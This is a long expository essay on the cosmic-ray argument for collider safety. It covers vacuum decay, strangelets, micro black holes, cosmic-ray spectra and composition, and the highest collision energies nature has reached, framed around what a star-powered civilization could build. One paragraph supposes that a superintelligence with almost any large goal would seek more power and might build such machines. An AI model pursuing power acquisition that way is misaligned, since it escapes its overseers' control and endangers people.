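# Collision energies a stellar-scale civilization could reach, and where cosmic rays stop vouching for safety

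## The cosmic-ray safety argument and the quantities it compares

A particle accelerator uses electric fields to drive charged particles, such as protons or the nuclei of heavy atoms, to nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams of these particles cross, and the energy of each collision can turn into particles that ordinary matter does not contain. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, runs the largest collider yet built, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in a ring 27 kilometres in circumference under the French–Swiss border. Cosmic rays are naturally accelerated protons and nuclei that arrive from space, and the fastest carry more than ten million times the energy of a proton in the LHC.

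Since the 1970s people have asked several times whether an accelerator could start something that would not stop until it had destroyed the Earth, or a good deal more than the Earth. The standard reply goes by the name of the cosmic ray argument, the term used in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on how to estimate small chances of very large disasters. In its simplest form it runs:

1. For billions of years cosmic rays have made collisions at least as violent as the machine's, and far more of them.
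2. If collisions of that sort could cause a disaster, some would have done so by now, and the damage would be plain.
3. Nobody sees any such damage.

So the chance of disaster in any one of the machine's collisions is extremely small. If N such collisions have occurred in nature without harm, the chance per collision is probably not much above 1/N, and a machine that makes n of them runs a total risk of at most about n/N.

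This reasoning is attractive because it doesn't require a correct theory of what happens inside the collision. It assumes only that the same collisions have the same consequences everywhere, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which collisions count as the same. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted another problem in 2005, which affects step 2. If a disaster leaves no observers, nobody can record it.

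### From the Bevalac to the LHC

*Probing the Improbable* traces the argument to a 1983 paper by the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, but a version of it appears in a one-page position paper from Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, dated May 1979, which Kapusta (2008) reprints in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. The laboratory was about to upgrade its Bevalac accelerator to handle nuclei as heavy as uranium. The theorists T. D. Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick had speculated that strongly compressed nuclear matter might settle into a denser and more stable form, and someone at a 1974 conference had asked whether such matter could grow. A committee of seven, including Lee, spent a day and a half on the question. They gave theoretical reasons for thinking it could not happen, and added that cosmic rays of similar energy have hit the Moon for billions of years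 without turning it into such matter.

Hut and Rees extended the argument to higher energies. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that cosmic rays striking the atmosphere make collisions of up to about a million GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts, a little more than the rest energy of a proton), and that accelerators might exceed that energy later in the century. The two therefore looked at cosmic rays that hit each other in open space, and concluded that many collisions had reached energies of around 10^11 GeV. They could use such distant collisions as evidence because the disaster they had in mind would spread at nearly the speed of light. If it had started anywhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which a light-speed signal could have reached us by now, it would already have reached us.

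The argument's first large-scale official use was for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which collides gold nuclei. In 1999, after a magazine article about the machine drew worried letters and newspaper coverage, the laboratory's director appointed four physicists to assess the risk. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) compares the 2×10^11 collisions expected at RHIC with some 10^47 comparable natural collisions in our past light cone. The ratio gives an upper bound of 2×10^-36 on the chance that RHIC would trigger the kind of disaster Hut and Rees had considered.

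Even so, the RHIC reviewers relied mainly on theory rather than on the cosmic-ray evidence. By contrast, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, based their method on collisions that have already occurred in nature, partly because it could then cover hazards that nobody had yet proposed. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, have since extended part of the analysis to a proposed collider of 100 TeV (a TeV is 1,000 GeV).

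### Three feared outcomes

Vacuum decay is the largest of the feared disasters. In quantum field theory, empty space is the state in which the fields that fill the universe sit at their lowest energy. But the lowest point nearby need not be the lowest point there is, in which case our vacuum is only metastable and a region of space could drop to a lower state. Such a region, or bubble, gains energy in proportion to its volume and pays for its wall in proportion to its surface. For a bubble of radius R with a thin wall, the balance is

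E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε,

where σ is the energy of the wall per unit area and ε the energy released per unit volume. Below R = 2σ/ε the bubble collapses. Above that size it grows, soon at almost the speed of light, and changes the properties of particles as it goes. The smallest bubble that grows is the critical bubble. Whether our vacuum is metastable at all is an open question: when Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, put it to 20 physicists, the answers ran from about zero to 95%, with a mean of 45.6%.

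Stable strange matter would threaten a planet or a star rather than all of space. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A third, heavier kind, the strange quark, normally decays within about a nanosecond, but theorists have speculated that matter with roughly equal amounts of all three might be more stable than nuclei. A small lump of this matter is called a strangelet. Jaffe and colleagues list four things that would all have to be true for a heavy-ion collider to be dangerous: strange matter is stable in bulk, strangelets last long enough to matter, a collision can make one, and its preferred electric charge is negative. The charge matters because a negative strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei. It would absorb a nucleus, become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. A positive strangelet would surround itself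 with electrons and remain as an unusual atom. The reviewers thought each of the four conditions unlikely, especially that a collision could make a strangelet, since strangelets are cold and heavy-ion collisions are extremely hot.

Under the ordinary theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make microscopic black holes, because the pull between two particles is far too weak. It might make them if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short distances, as some theories propose. Such a hole should evaporate in about 10^-27 seconds, through the process that Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. Some people fear that a hole could instead fail to evaporate, come to rest inside the Earth and absorb the planet from the inside.

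This hazard also shows why physicists wanted an argument that did not depend on theory. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the theorist Frank Wilczek ruled out black holes at accelerators of that era during the RHIC controversy, but later work in string theory undermined his assumptions. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, responded by supposing that Hawking was wrong and asking what astronomers would then see. Opponents of the LHC also sued. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how the suits failed on jurisdictional grounds, so no judge ruled on the physics.

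### Energy, cross-section and luminosity

A collision cannot spend all its energy on making new things. If a fast particle hits one at rest, the debris has to carry the original momentum forward, and most of the energy goes into that motion. What remains is the centre-of-mass energy, written √s, and it comes out the same for every observer. In units where the speed of light is 1, s is the square of the total energy minus the square of the total momentum. For a particle of energy E and momentum p that strikes a particle of equal mass m at rest,

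s = (E + m)² − p² = 2Em + 2m², so √s ≈ √(2Em) when E is large.

When two equal particles of energy E meet head-on, their momenta cancel, so nothing has to move forward afterwards and √s = 2E. Doubling √s therefore requires doubling the energy of each beam, whereas in a fixed-target collision, with one particle at rest, it requires quadrupling the beam energy.

The LHC was designed for 7 TeV per proton, so √s is 14 TeV, or 14,000 GeV. A cosmic-ray proton hitting a proton at rest needs about 10^8 GeV to match that. Ellis and colleagues put the arrival rate of such particles at 5×10^-14 per second on each square centimetre of the Earth, which gives more than 3×10^22 hits over the whole surface in 4.5 billion years. They expected the two main LHC detectors to see about 2×10^17 collisions between them. On these figures, the Earth has already undergone roughly a hundred thousand times as many such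 collisions as the whole LHC programme would produce in those detectors.

Total energy is a poor guide to danger. Jaffe and colleagues point out that if total energy determined the risk, a batter hitting a fastball would be running a riskier experiment than any accelerator does. The danger depends on how much energy is packed into a very small volume, so the relevant √s is that of the point-like constituents that collide, which are the quarks inside a proton and the gluons that bind them.

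How often particles collide depends on two quantities. The cross-section is the effective target area for a given kind of collision, and the luminosity is the rate at which a collider creates opportunities for collisions. Their product is the number of events per second. The LHC's design luminosity is 10^34 per square centimetre per second, and the cross-section for any collision between protons is about 10^-25 square centimetres, which gives about a billion collisions a second. Nearly all of these are glancing. In a hard collision, two constituents meet with most of the available energy. The cross-section for this is roughly 1/s, or about 2×10^-36 square centimetres at 14 TeV, which gives roughly one event every 50 seconds. Even this estimate is too high, because a quark or gluon usually carries only a small share of its proton's energy.

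Under the 1/s rule, a collider with ten times the energy needs a hundred times the luminosity to keep the same rate of hard collisions. The rule does not by itself undermine the comparison with cosmic rays. If cosmic rays and the collider produce collisions between the same particles at the same √s, the cross-section is the same for both and cancels.

The Planck energy, about 1.2×10^19 GeV, is at the far end of the scale, where quantum effects of gravity should become strong. It is nearly 10^15 times the energy of an LHC collision and about 10^8 times the 10^11 GeV that Hut and Rees found for cosmic rays in space.

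### A civilization with the power of a star

No machine on Earth will come near that upper range. The natural unit for asking who might build one is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power they command. Lacki (2015), in *SETI at Planck Energy*, uses the version

K = 2.0 + 0.1 log₁₀(L/L☉),

where L is the civilization's power output and L☉ that of the Sun, 3.8×10^26 watts. A civilization that uses the full output of one star has K = 2, and one that uses ten billion stars, roughly a galaxy, has K = 3. Humanity, at some 2×10^13 watts, comes out near 0.7. A stellar-scale civilization is one at about K = 2 that can also build across a planetary system. It would have about three billion billion times the power that the LHC draws.

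A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than people at practically every kind of thinking, might run such a civilization or be one. Computation takes power, so a system with almost any large goal has some reason to want more of it, and a system that can copy itself and direct machines that build more machines need not wait for a population to grow. It is less clear whether it would then build accelerators, since it might learn what it wants to know about physics by calculation, or not care. Lacki, writing about extraterrestrials, proposes curiosity as a motive for engineering on this scale, and points out that such things go unbuilt only if every group in every era refrains from building them. The same reasoning applies to superintelligences.

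Physicists disagree sharply about whether it would matter if someone did. Stone and colleagues also asked their 20 respondents how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger vacuum decay, if the vacuum is metastable. The mean answer was 18.8%, but eleven respondents answered zero and five answered 90% or more. Several of the eleven gave a form of the cosmic ray argument, that the universe has already produced the conditions of any experiment anyone could run. The five reasoned that a sufficiently advanced civilization can do whatever the laws of physics allow, and suggestions for the means included accelerators as large as the Sun or with Planck-scale energies. The respondents were a small fraction of the 105 people approached, and some who declined feared alarming headlines. Stone and colleagues sensibly suggest that a more detailed account of the universe's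 past, and of the limits on any plausible technology, might settle the disagreement.

### Five things that must match

The natural record is the set of collisions that physicists have observed in nature, or calculated to have happened there, without disaster. It is evidence that a machine is safe only if the machine's collisions resemble the natural ones in the five respects that could affect safety, and a machine can match in four of these but differ in the fifth.

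1. Energy. The natural collisions must reach at least the machine's √s, reckoned for the particles that really meet.

2. Number of collisions. There must have been many more of them than the machine will make. One natural collision at a given energy proves very little about a machine that makes a billion a second.

3. Kind of particle. A physicist's recollections in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* include the moment when he first thought that a collider might create a vacuum bubble. He reassured himself that the early universe had seen every possible collision, and a colleague answered that nobody had collided two nuclei of lead. The objection has a measurable cost. The RHIC bound of 2×10^-36 holds for iron nuclei, which are common in cosmic rays; for gold, which is much rarer, it weakens to 2×10^-26.

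4. Motion of the products. Whatever a cosmic ray makes when it hits a body at rest flies onward at nearly the speed of light, and may pass straight through the Earth or break up on the way. Head-on beams can leave the same object almost standing still. This matters for strangelets and black holes, which have to stop somewhere before they can grow. It makes no difference to a vacuum bubble, which would expand however fast it was moving at the start.

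5. Number of particles meeting at once. Cosmic rays collide in twos, perhaps very occasionally in threes. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that a thousand of them have never met at one point at the energies relevant to vacuum decay, even on the most generous assumptions about how densely their sources pack them. A builder with enough beams could aim them all at the same spot.

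## Working out the collision energies nature has reached

The highest energy measured for a single cosmic ray is 320 EeV, recorded by the Fly's Eye detector in 1991. An EeV is 10^18 electronvolts, or a billion GeV, so the particle carried about 51 joules, enough to lift a five-kilogram weight by a metre. The second highest is about 240 EeV, from a particle nicknamed Amaterasu that the Telescope Array in Utah detected in May 2021 (Zhang 2026, *Source models of ultrahigh-energy cosmic rays*). *The Global Cosmic Ray Observatory* (Fujii 2025) gives Amaterasu's energy as 244 EeV, with a statistical error of ±29 EeV and a systematic error of +51/−76 EeV. If the two errors are independent, the combined range is about 163 to 303 EeV.

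The errors are this large because observers don't detect the particle directly. It hits a nucleus high in the atmosphere and starts a shower of secondary particles. Observers estimate the original energy from the particles that reach detectors on the ground and from the faint ultraviolet light that the shower produces in the air. These estimates can change years later. The most powerful shower recorded by the Yakutsk array in Siberia, in 1989, was first estimated at 120 EeV, then at 170–200 EeV in a later analysis, and now at 110 EeV (Glushkov, Lebedev and colleagues, 2025, *Giant Atmospheric Showers Detected by the Yakutsk Extensive Air Showers Array*). The 1991 record also rests on a single shower and deserves the same caution.

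### The drop above 40 EeV

Particles like these are rare even among cosmic rays, because the flux falls steeply above about 40 EeV. The best measurement comes from the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina. Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Spectrum of Ultra-High Energy Cosmic Rays*, used about 310,000 particles above 2.5 EeV from 19 years of data. They fitted the flux per unit of energy with a power law, E^-γ, whose exponent changes at three energies. Between 13 and 48 EeV, γ is 2.99, so doubling the energy cuts this flux about eightfold. Above 48 EeV, γ is 5.3, and doubling the energy cuts it about fortyfold. *Measurement of the cosmic-ray energy spectrum above 2.5 EeV* (2025) adds the first spectrum from the observatory's second phase of operation, which agrees with the earlier data.

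Integrating this fit gives a rate of about one particle above 100 EeV per square kilometre of ground every 1,300 years, or about 400,000 a year over the whole Earth.

The Telescope Array also detects the drop, though at 68 EeV instead of 48. Kim, Ivanov and Thomson (2025), in *Features in the Cosmic Ray Energy Spectrum*, report 97 particles above that energy, compared with about 174 expected from a spectrum without a break. A shortfall that large would occur by chance about once in six billion tries. The two observatories' flux measurements differ at the highest energies, where the Telescope Array's is higher. The difference is eight standard deviations over their full fields of view. It shrinks to 1.8 in the part of the sky that both observe, but only after the Telescope Array team excludes regions where it finds an excess. Kim (2026), in *Recent Findings from the Telescope Array Experiment*,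 concludes that the difference is real and that more of these particles arrive from the northern sky than from the southern.

One explanation for the drop, proposed in 1966, is the GZK cut-off, named after Greisen, Zatsepin and Kuzmin. Space is full of microwave photons left over from the hot early universe, each with well under a thousandth of an electronvolt of energy. A proton of 100 EeV moves so fast that, in its rest frame, an oncoming photon has about 140 million electronvolts, roughly enough to make a pion. Making the pion takes energy from the proton. Because some photons have more than the average energy, the effect begins at about 50 EeV. Heavy nuclei lose energy when the photons knock pieces off them. Fujii notes that, in both cases, particles above the GZK cut-off can reach us only from within about 50–100 megaparsecs, or 160–330 million light years.

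The other explanation is that the sources cannot accelerate particles much beyond this energy. Which explanation is correct matters for safety. If photons cause the drop, the sources may be producing particles with energies well above 320 EeV that never reach us. If the limit is in the sources, 320 EeV is probably close to the highest energy that particles reach in nature today.

### From particle energy to collision energy

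Suppose for now that the record particle was a proton. If it hits another proton at rest, then

√s ≈ √(2Em) = √(2 × 3.2×10^11 × 0.94) GeV ≈ 775,000 GeV,

or 775 TeV, about 55 times the LHC's design energy. The same sum for Amaterasu gives 677 TeV. Because of the square root, the large error on Amaterasu's energy shrinks to a range of about 550 to 750 TeV.

Two such record protons colliding head-on would have √s = 2E, or about 6×10^11 GeV. That is some 800,000 times the energy of the fixed-target collision, but only about one 20-millionth of the Planck energy. Every cosmic ray that enters the atmosphere hits something, so the fixed-target collision certainly happened. Nobody has seen two cosmic rays collide in space, so the head-on figure counts as evidence only if a calculation shows that such collisions have occurred.

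### Counting head-on collisions in the past light cone

Two particles of 50 EeV that meet head-on have √s = 10^11 GeV, the energy that Hut and Rees used. The number of such meetings in our past light cone is roughly

N ≈ n² σ c T R³,

where n is the number of particles per unit volume, σ the cross-section, c the speed of light, T the time available and R the size of the region. A single particle sweeps out a volume σc each second and so collides nσc times a second. The region holds nR³ particles, and they have had a time T to do it in. The inputs are:

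1. Density. The Auger fit gives 4.8×10^-3 particles above 50 EeV per square kilometre per steradian per year. Multiplying by 4π, to include all directions, and dividing by c gives n ≈ 6.4×10^-15 per cubic kilometre. That is one particle in a cube 54,000 km on a side.

2. Cross-section. For hard collisions, 1/s at 10^11 GeV comes to about 3.9×10^-50 square centimetres.

3. Time and volume. Strumia takes T as 10 billion years and R as 10 billion light years.

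Multiplying these gives about 1.3×10^4 collisions. Hut and Rees estimated about 10^5 in 1983. The difference matters less in terms of energy, because the count depends so steeply on energy that a factor of ten in the count corresponds to a shift of only about 25% in √s.

The formula also overestimates the number somewhat. It treats every pair as meeting exactly head-on, counts each pair twice, and takes the volume of the past light cone to be T times R³, which is too large by a factor of about seven on Strumia's more careful expression (which ignores the recent acceleration of cosmic expansion). Allowing for all this, and for pairs of unequal energy, reduces the number to about 10^3. The 14% uncertainty in Auger's energy scale changes it by a factor of three in either direction.

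A bigger assumption is that the density near the Earth holds everywhere. Particles above the cut-off come from our own neighbourhood, which makes up perhaps a ten-thousandth of the volume in the formula. If the northern and southern skies really differ, even that neighbourhood is uneven. Uniform density is also a poor assumption around the sources, where crowding could raise the number of collisions enormously.

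How fast does the count fall at higher energies? When the flux goes as E^-3, the number of particles above a given energy goes as E^-2. The count contains the square of that number, which gives E^-4, and the cross-section contributes another E^-2. So

N ∝ E^-6.

Strumia's simplified flux has this slope, and his formula gives roughly 10^4 collisions at 10^11 GeV. But the sixth power holds only below the last break in the spectrum. With γ = 5.3, the density of particles above E falls as E^-4.3 and the number of collisions falls as E^-10.6. Doubling √s from 10^11 to 2×10^11 GeV then divides that number by about 1,500, which leaves between one and ten collisions. Cosmic rays have probably never had a hard collision with each other in open space above about 2×10^11 GeV. Strumia's fuller integral, with no crowding, also puts the highest collision energy at around the cut-off.

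Nature has produced particles of 320 EeV, but a hard collision between two of them, at 6×10^11 GeV, has almost certainly never happened outside their sources. If the Auger fit continues up to 320 EeV, the expected number of such collisions between protons is about 4×10^-5 for the whole past light cone.

### If every collision counts

The count is far higher if it includes glancing collisions. The cross-section for proton collisions of all kinds grows only slowly with energy, so the LHC's value of 10^-25 square centimetres can serve as an estimate. Putting it into the same formula gives about 3×10^28 collisions above 10^11 GeV, instead of 10^4, and about 4×10^21 even at 6×10^11 GeV.

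The relevant count depends on the process feared. If two whole protons passing through each other at enormous speed could cause the harm, the right count is 10^28, and nature has produced a very large number of relevant collisions. If the harm requires most of the energy to arrive at a point, as one would expect for creating a very heavy new particle, only the hard collisions are evidence. The same distinction applies to fixed-target collisions. By the same extrapolation, about 10^13 particles of at least 320 EeV have hit the Earth in its lifetime. All of them collided with something, but probably none of those collisions was a hard one at 775 TeV.

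Counting the same kind of collision for both nature and the collider matters most. Nearly all of a collider's collisions are glancing, so comparing its total with nature's hard collisions would make it look far more dangerous than it is, while comparing its hard collisions with nature's glancing ones would make it look far safer.

### Protons or nuclei

All of this assumed protons. An iron nucleus has 56 nucleons (protons and neutrons), and they share its energy. Since the danger depends on how tightly the energy is packed, the relevant √s is that of one pair of nucleons. For a fixed total energy E and a nucleus of A nucleons, √s per pair falls as 1/A in a head-on collision between two such nuclei. It falls only as 1/√A against a proton at rest. For a cosmic ray of 320 EeV this gives:

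| If the particle is | Energy per nucleon | √s on a proton at rest | √s head-on, two alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| a proton (A = 1) | 320 EeV | 775 TeV | 6×10^11 GeV |
| oxygen (A = 16) | 20 EeV | 194 TeV | 4×10^10 GeV |
| iron (A = 56) | 5.7 EeV | 104 TeV | 1×10^10 GeV |
| platinum (A = 195) | 1.6 EeV | 56 TeV | 3×10^9 GeV |

If the record particle was iron, the head-on collision energy drops from 6×10^11 to about 10^10 GeV. Reaching 10^11 GeV per pair with iron would take nuclei of 2,800 EeV, nearly nine times the highest energy measured. In fixed-target collisions, an iron nucleus at the record energy barely matches the proposed 100 TeV proton collider, and a platinum nucleus falls short. If the record particle was either of these, the safety argument for such a collider would depend on protons and light nuclei of lower energy, which are far more common.

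These more common particles also keep the number of collisions at 10^10 GeV high. Two protons need only 5 EeV each to reach that energy, and the Auger flux above 5 EeV is more than a hundred times the flux above 50 EeV. If one in ten of these particles is a proton, the light-cone formula gives about 4×10^8 hard collisions at 10^10 GeV or more. A heavy composition therefore lowers the highest collision energy in the natural record by a factor of about 20 to 60, but still leaves many collisions at lower energies as evidence.

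### The evidence on composition

The main evidence is the depth in the atmosphere at which a shower contains the most particles. A nucleus behaves roughly like a bundle of separate nucleons, each of which starts a weaker shower, and weaker showers peak higher up. Proton showers should therefore peak deeper than iron showers.

Kim reports that shower depths in four years of data from the Telescope Array's fourfold extension match those of simulated proton showers, both on average and in how the average grows with energy. However, few of these showers are above 10 EeV, and the simulations have to extrapolate the physics of collisions far beyond the energies that accelerators have tested.

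Auger's much larger sample supports the opposite conclusion. *Combined fit above 0.1 EeV to the cosmic-ray spectrum and composition* (Roulet, 2025) fits Auger's spectrum and shower depths together, using a model whose sources emit hydrogen, helium, nitrogen, silicon and iron, each up to an energy proportional to its electric charge. This is expected if magnetic fields do the accelerating, because how strongly they bend a nucleus's path depends on its charge. In the population that dominates at high energies, the limit is between 1.4 and 6.3 EeV per unit of charge, depending on how sharp a cut-off the model assumes. Protons then fade out at a few EeV and iron nuclei at up to about 160 EeV, so the mixture gets heavier as the energy rises. This result also favours the view that the sources cause much of the drop in flux.

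The fit does allow some very fast protons. It includes a second population of sources, which emit lighter particles with a steeply falling spectrum. The data hardly constrain where that spectrum cuts off, and in three of the four versions the cut-off rose to the highest value the fit allowed, 100 EeV per unit of charge. The inferred masses also depend on which shower simulation is used. Zhang's review points out that the two observatories' depth measurements are consistent with each other, so the argument is mostly about how to interpret them. One extreme interpretation is that all cosmic rays above about 40 EeV are iron nuclei. *A Heavy-Metal Scenario of Ultra-High-Energy Cosmic Rays* (2025) starts from that assumption, shifts the simulated depths, and then tests which mixture of nuclei fits.

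Arrival directions offer a check that doesn't rely on shower simulations. Magnetic fields bend the paths of highly charged nuclei more than those of protons, so protons above 100 EeV should point back roughly to the nearby galaxies where their sources presumably are. According to Kim, the 19 particles above 100 EeV in the Telescope Array's sample show no such pattern. Explaining this requires either particles heavier than iron, or protons or helium traveling through magnetic fields between galaxies that are stronger than about 20 billionths of a gauss. Unless the fields are that strong, the observatory's shower depths suggest lighter particles than its arrival directions do.

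In *Ultraheavy Ultrahigh-Energy Cosmic Rays*, accepted by *Physical Review Letters* in February 2026, Zhang, Murase and colleagues (2024) calculated how nuclei heavier than iron would fare on the way to us. Existing software stopped at iron, so they added reaction rates for isotopes up to uranium. They found that below about 300 EeV these nuclei travel significantly further than protons or medium-sized nuclei before losing their energy. Merging neutron stars and collapsing massive stars could make them, plausibly in sufficient numbers. An ultraheavy nucleus would also help explain why Amaterasu seems to have come from a region of space with few galaxies, because magnetic fields would have bent its path enough for its source to lie elsewhere.

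This is a good case that ultraheavy nuclei could be present among cosmic rays, but it is weaker evidence that they are. When Zhang and colleagues added them to a model of ordinary nuclei, the fit to the Telescope Array data improved modestly, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The fit to the Auger data, which have much smaller errors, did not improve. The paper therefore also presents its results as upper limits.

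It is harder to tell what kind of particle caused the giant Yakutsk showers. Heavier nuclei produce more muons (heavy relatives of the electron), and in the 1989 shower Glushkov and colleagues find about twice as many as their simulation predicts for a proton and 1.4 times as many as it predicts for iron. The particle might have been heavier than iron, but simulations that underestimate muons would produce the same excess, and Glushkov and colleagues don't rule out an unknown kind of particle.

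The mixture of cosmic rays seems most likely to get heavier with energy, and the share of protons at the very top is unknown and possibly close to zero. Safety arguments based on the natural record should therefore use about 10^10 GeV per nucleon pair as the upper end for head-on collisions. The higher figure of 10^11 GeV holds only if enough of the top particles are protons. If Zhang and colleagues are right about ultraheavy nuclei, showers above 100 EeV should on average peak even higher in the atmosphere than iron showers do. Auger's upgraded detectors can look for this, and so could the Global Cosmic Ray Observatory, a proposed set of arrays that would cover 60,000 square kilometres and start full operation after 2030. Its target precision would easily separate a proton from an iron nucleus in a single shower, but would only just separate iron from platinum.

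## Counting natural collisions that happen out of our sight

The estimate of about a thousand hard collisions above 10^11 GeV assumes that cosmic rays are spread evenly through space, although they must be far more crowded near their sources. The number of collisions in a given volume grows with the square of the density. If the same particles were confined to a tenth of the space, each would collide with ten times as many others.

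Strumia allows for this with a multiplier, the source enhancement factor. If n is the density of cosmic rays at a given place and time, and angle brackets mean an average over our whole past light cone, then

F = ⟨n²⟩ / ⟨n⟩².

An even spread gives F = 1. For any other arrangement, multiplying the open-space count by F gives the true number of collisions.

### Crowding near the sources

To estimate F, Strumia supposes that there are N_s sources, each active for a time T_s and surrounded by a region of size R_s in which a particle stays for a time τ_s. With R and T as before (10 billion light years and 10 billion years), he gets

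F ≈ (1/N_s) × (τ_s T / T_s²) × (R/R_s)³.

Because of the cube, small sources give by far the largest values of F. His largest candidate sources are active galaxies, where matter falling towards a giant central black hole powers jets of fast particles. If they accelerate cosmic rays across a region a megaparsec wide (3.3 million light years), F is about 10^6. If the acceleration happens right beside the black hole, F is about 10^28, or 10^35 if it happens mostly in brief episodes when the hole tears a star apart. His smallest candidates are magnetars, neutron stars with the strongest magnetic fields known. A magnetar's field lasts about 10,000 years. F is 10^38 if the star accelerates cosmic rays throughout that time, and 10^59 if it does so mainly in the first ten seconds after it forms.

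These figures are almost certainly too high. The formula in effect puts all the universe's cosmic rays inside the sources active at any moment, which would be correct only if cosmic rays never left their sources. A particle that crosses a magnetar's surroundings in 30 microseconds spends almost all its life elsewhere. In the ten-second case, the formula implies about 10^53 joules of cosmic rays above 50 EeV around a single neutron star, roughly half a million times the energy equivalent of the star's mass.

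If particles leave after τ_s while the source keeps emitting for T_s, the estimate becomes

F ≈ (1/N_s) × (τ_s² / (T_s T)) × (R/R_s)³,

which applies when τ_s is shorter than T_s. The same inputs then give much smaller factors:

| Source | N_s | R_s | T_s | F, Strumia | F, if particles leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active galaxy, wide region | 10^11 | 1 megaparsec | 10^5 years | 10^6 | no enhancement |
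| Active galaxy, beside the black hole | 10^11 | 3×10^8 km | 10^5 years | 10^28 | 3×10^8 |
| Magnetar, while its field lasts | 10^19 | 10 km | 10^4 years | 10^38 | 10^9 |
| Magnetar, first ten seconds | 10^19 | 10 km | 10 seconds | 10^59 | 3×10^19 |

The wide regions give no enhancement because 10^11 of them would more than fill the available space. For the compact sources, even the reduced factors are large enough to matter. The expected number of hard head-on collisions between protons at the record energy in open space is 4×10^-5, so an enhancement of 25,000 would make one likely.

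But nobody has identified the sources, so all four inputs are guesses. Zhang cites a study of arrival directions which found that, if the sources are bursts in star-forming galaxies, there are between 50 and 30,000 a year per cubic gigaparsec. Strumia's 10^19 magnetars correspond to about 30 million a year in the same volume. With fewer sources, each must emit more particles, so F would rise at least a thousandfold. Energy losses on the way to us also raise F. If particles above the GZK cut-off survive for only a few hundred million years, the sources must have emitted perhaps thirty times as many as exist now, which could raise the number of collisions by another factor of a thousand.

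The directions in which the particles travel could push the other way. Two particles of energy E whose paths cross at an angle θ have

√s = 2E sin(θ/2).

Particles in a narrow jet travel almost side by side, and at an angle of 6 degrees √s is only a twentieth of its head-on value. Strumia expects the geometry of the sources to favour high-energy collisions, because inflowing particles run into outgoing jets at the magnetic poles. But these collisions reach a high √s only if the inflowing particles are also very energetic.

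Crowding also can't raise the energy of any individual particle. For that, the spectrum near the sources would have to extend beyond the drop observed at Earth, as it might if photons in space cause the drop. Suppose that the flux near the sources keeps falling as E^-3 with no cut-off. The number of collisions then falls as the sixth power of energy, and the highest energy at which at least one hard collision is likely is

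√s ≈ 10^11 GeV × (10^4 F)^(1/6).

This gives 1.5×10^13 GeV for F = 10^9, and 10^15 GeV for F = 10^20, the value Strumia uses for illustration. For F = 10^59 it exceeds the Planck energy, which mostly shows that the spectrum has to end somewhere. Even a collision at 10^15 GeV needs two particles with about 1,600 times the record energy. Strumia points out that whatever accelerates the particles should impose its own cut-off.

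### The Hillas limit

A magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle into a circle. For a particle of energy E and charge Ze (Z is 1 for a proton and 26 for an iron nucleus) in a field B, the radius of the circle is E/(ZecB). Most proposed natural accelerators work by keeping a particle inside a magnetized region while it gains energy, often over many crossings. Once the circle is larger than the region, the particle escapes. Setting the radius equal to the region's size R gives the Hillas limit:

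E_max = Z e c B R.

*Closing in on the origin of Galactic cosmic rays using multimessenger information* (2020) treats this as a necessary condition for any mechanism, though energy losses or slow acceleration may stop the particle sooner. In a shock wave moving at a fraction β of the speed of light, the limit is multiplied by β. Supernova remnant shocks move at around 1/300 of light speed, and according to *High Energy Neutrinos and Cosmic Rays* (2012), no known object with shocks that slow is large and magnetized enough to bring a proton to 10^20 eV.

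A region 1,000 light years across with a field of one microgauss, weaker than is typical between the stars of our galaxy, can hold protons up to about 3×10^17 eV. Reaching 10^21 eV takes a product of size and field several thousand times larger. Lacki estimates that this is about the maximum energy for protons and neutrons in actual astrophysical objects, and going higher is hard for two reasons.

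One is the power a source needs, which rises as the square of the particle energy because a moving magnetic field carries energy in proportion to (BR)². By Zhang's formula, an object that accelerates protons to 10^20 eV must put out at least 10^38 watts. For 10^21 eV it needs 10^40 watts, or about 26 trillion Suns, which is roughly the output of the brightest quasars. Gamma-ray bursts appear to reach 10^44 to 10^46 watts, but their material moves so close to the speed of light that the power requirement rises by a factor of 10^4 to 10^6, so their limit is also near 10^21 eV.

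Radiation also limits the energy a particle can reach. A charged particle loses energy to radiation when its path curves, and it loses more in a smaller region with a stronger field, where its path bends more sharply. In *TeV signatures of compact UHECR accelerators*, Neronov, Tinyakov and Tkachev simulated protons near a spinning black hole of ten billion solar masses in a field of around 10^4 gauss. The size of the region and the strength of the field would allow 10^22 eV, but the protons radiate away most of the energy they gain and only just exceed 10^20 eV. In a much stronger field, their radiation creates electron-positron pairs that short-circuit the accelerator.

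Osmanov (2026), in *Shock acceleration in vortex driven magnetic fields of black holes*, considered far stronger magnetic fields that theorists have proposed for giant black holes, and found that shocks there could accelerate protons to at most 4×10^17 eV. Stronger fields lower this limit because radiation losses grow faster with field strength than acceleration does.

The radiation limit of Neronov and colleagues casts doubt on the magnetar figures. In a ten-kilometre region with a field of 10^15 gauss, it limits protons to only about 10^18 eV, a fiftieth of what the 10^11 GeV collisions require. Magnetars could still produce faster protons further out, where the field is weaker, but the protons would be less densely packed in that larger region.

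If protons in any known kind of object reach at most 10^21 eV, a head-on collision between two of them has a √s of at most about 2×10^12 GeV. With an E^-3 spectrum extending that far, an enhancement of about 6,000 would make one such hard collision likely. Iron's charge raises the energy limit by a factor of 26, but its 56 nucleons share that energy, so each gets less than half of what a lone proton could reach.

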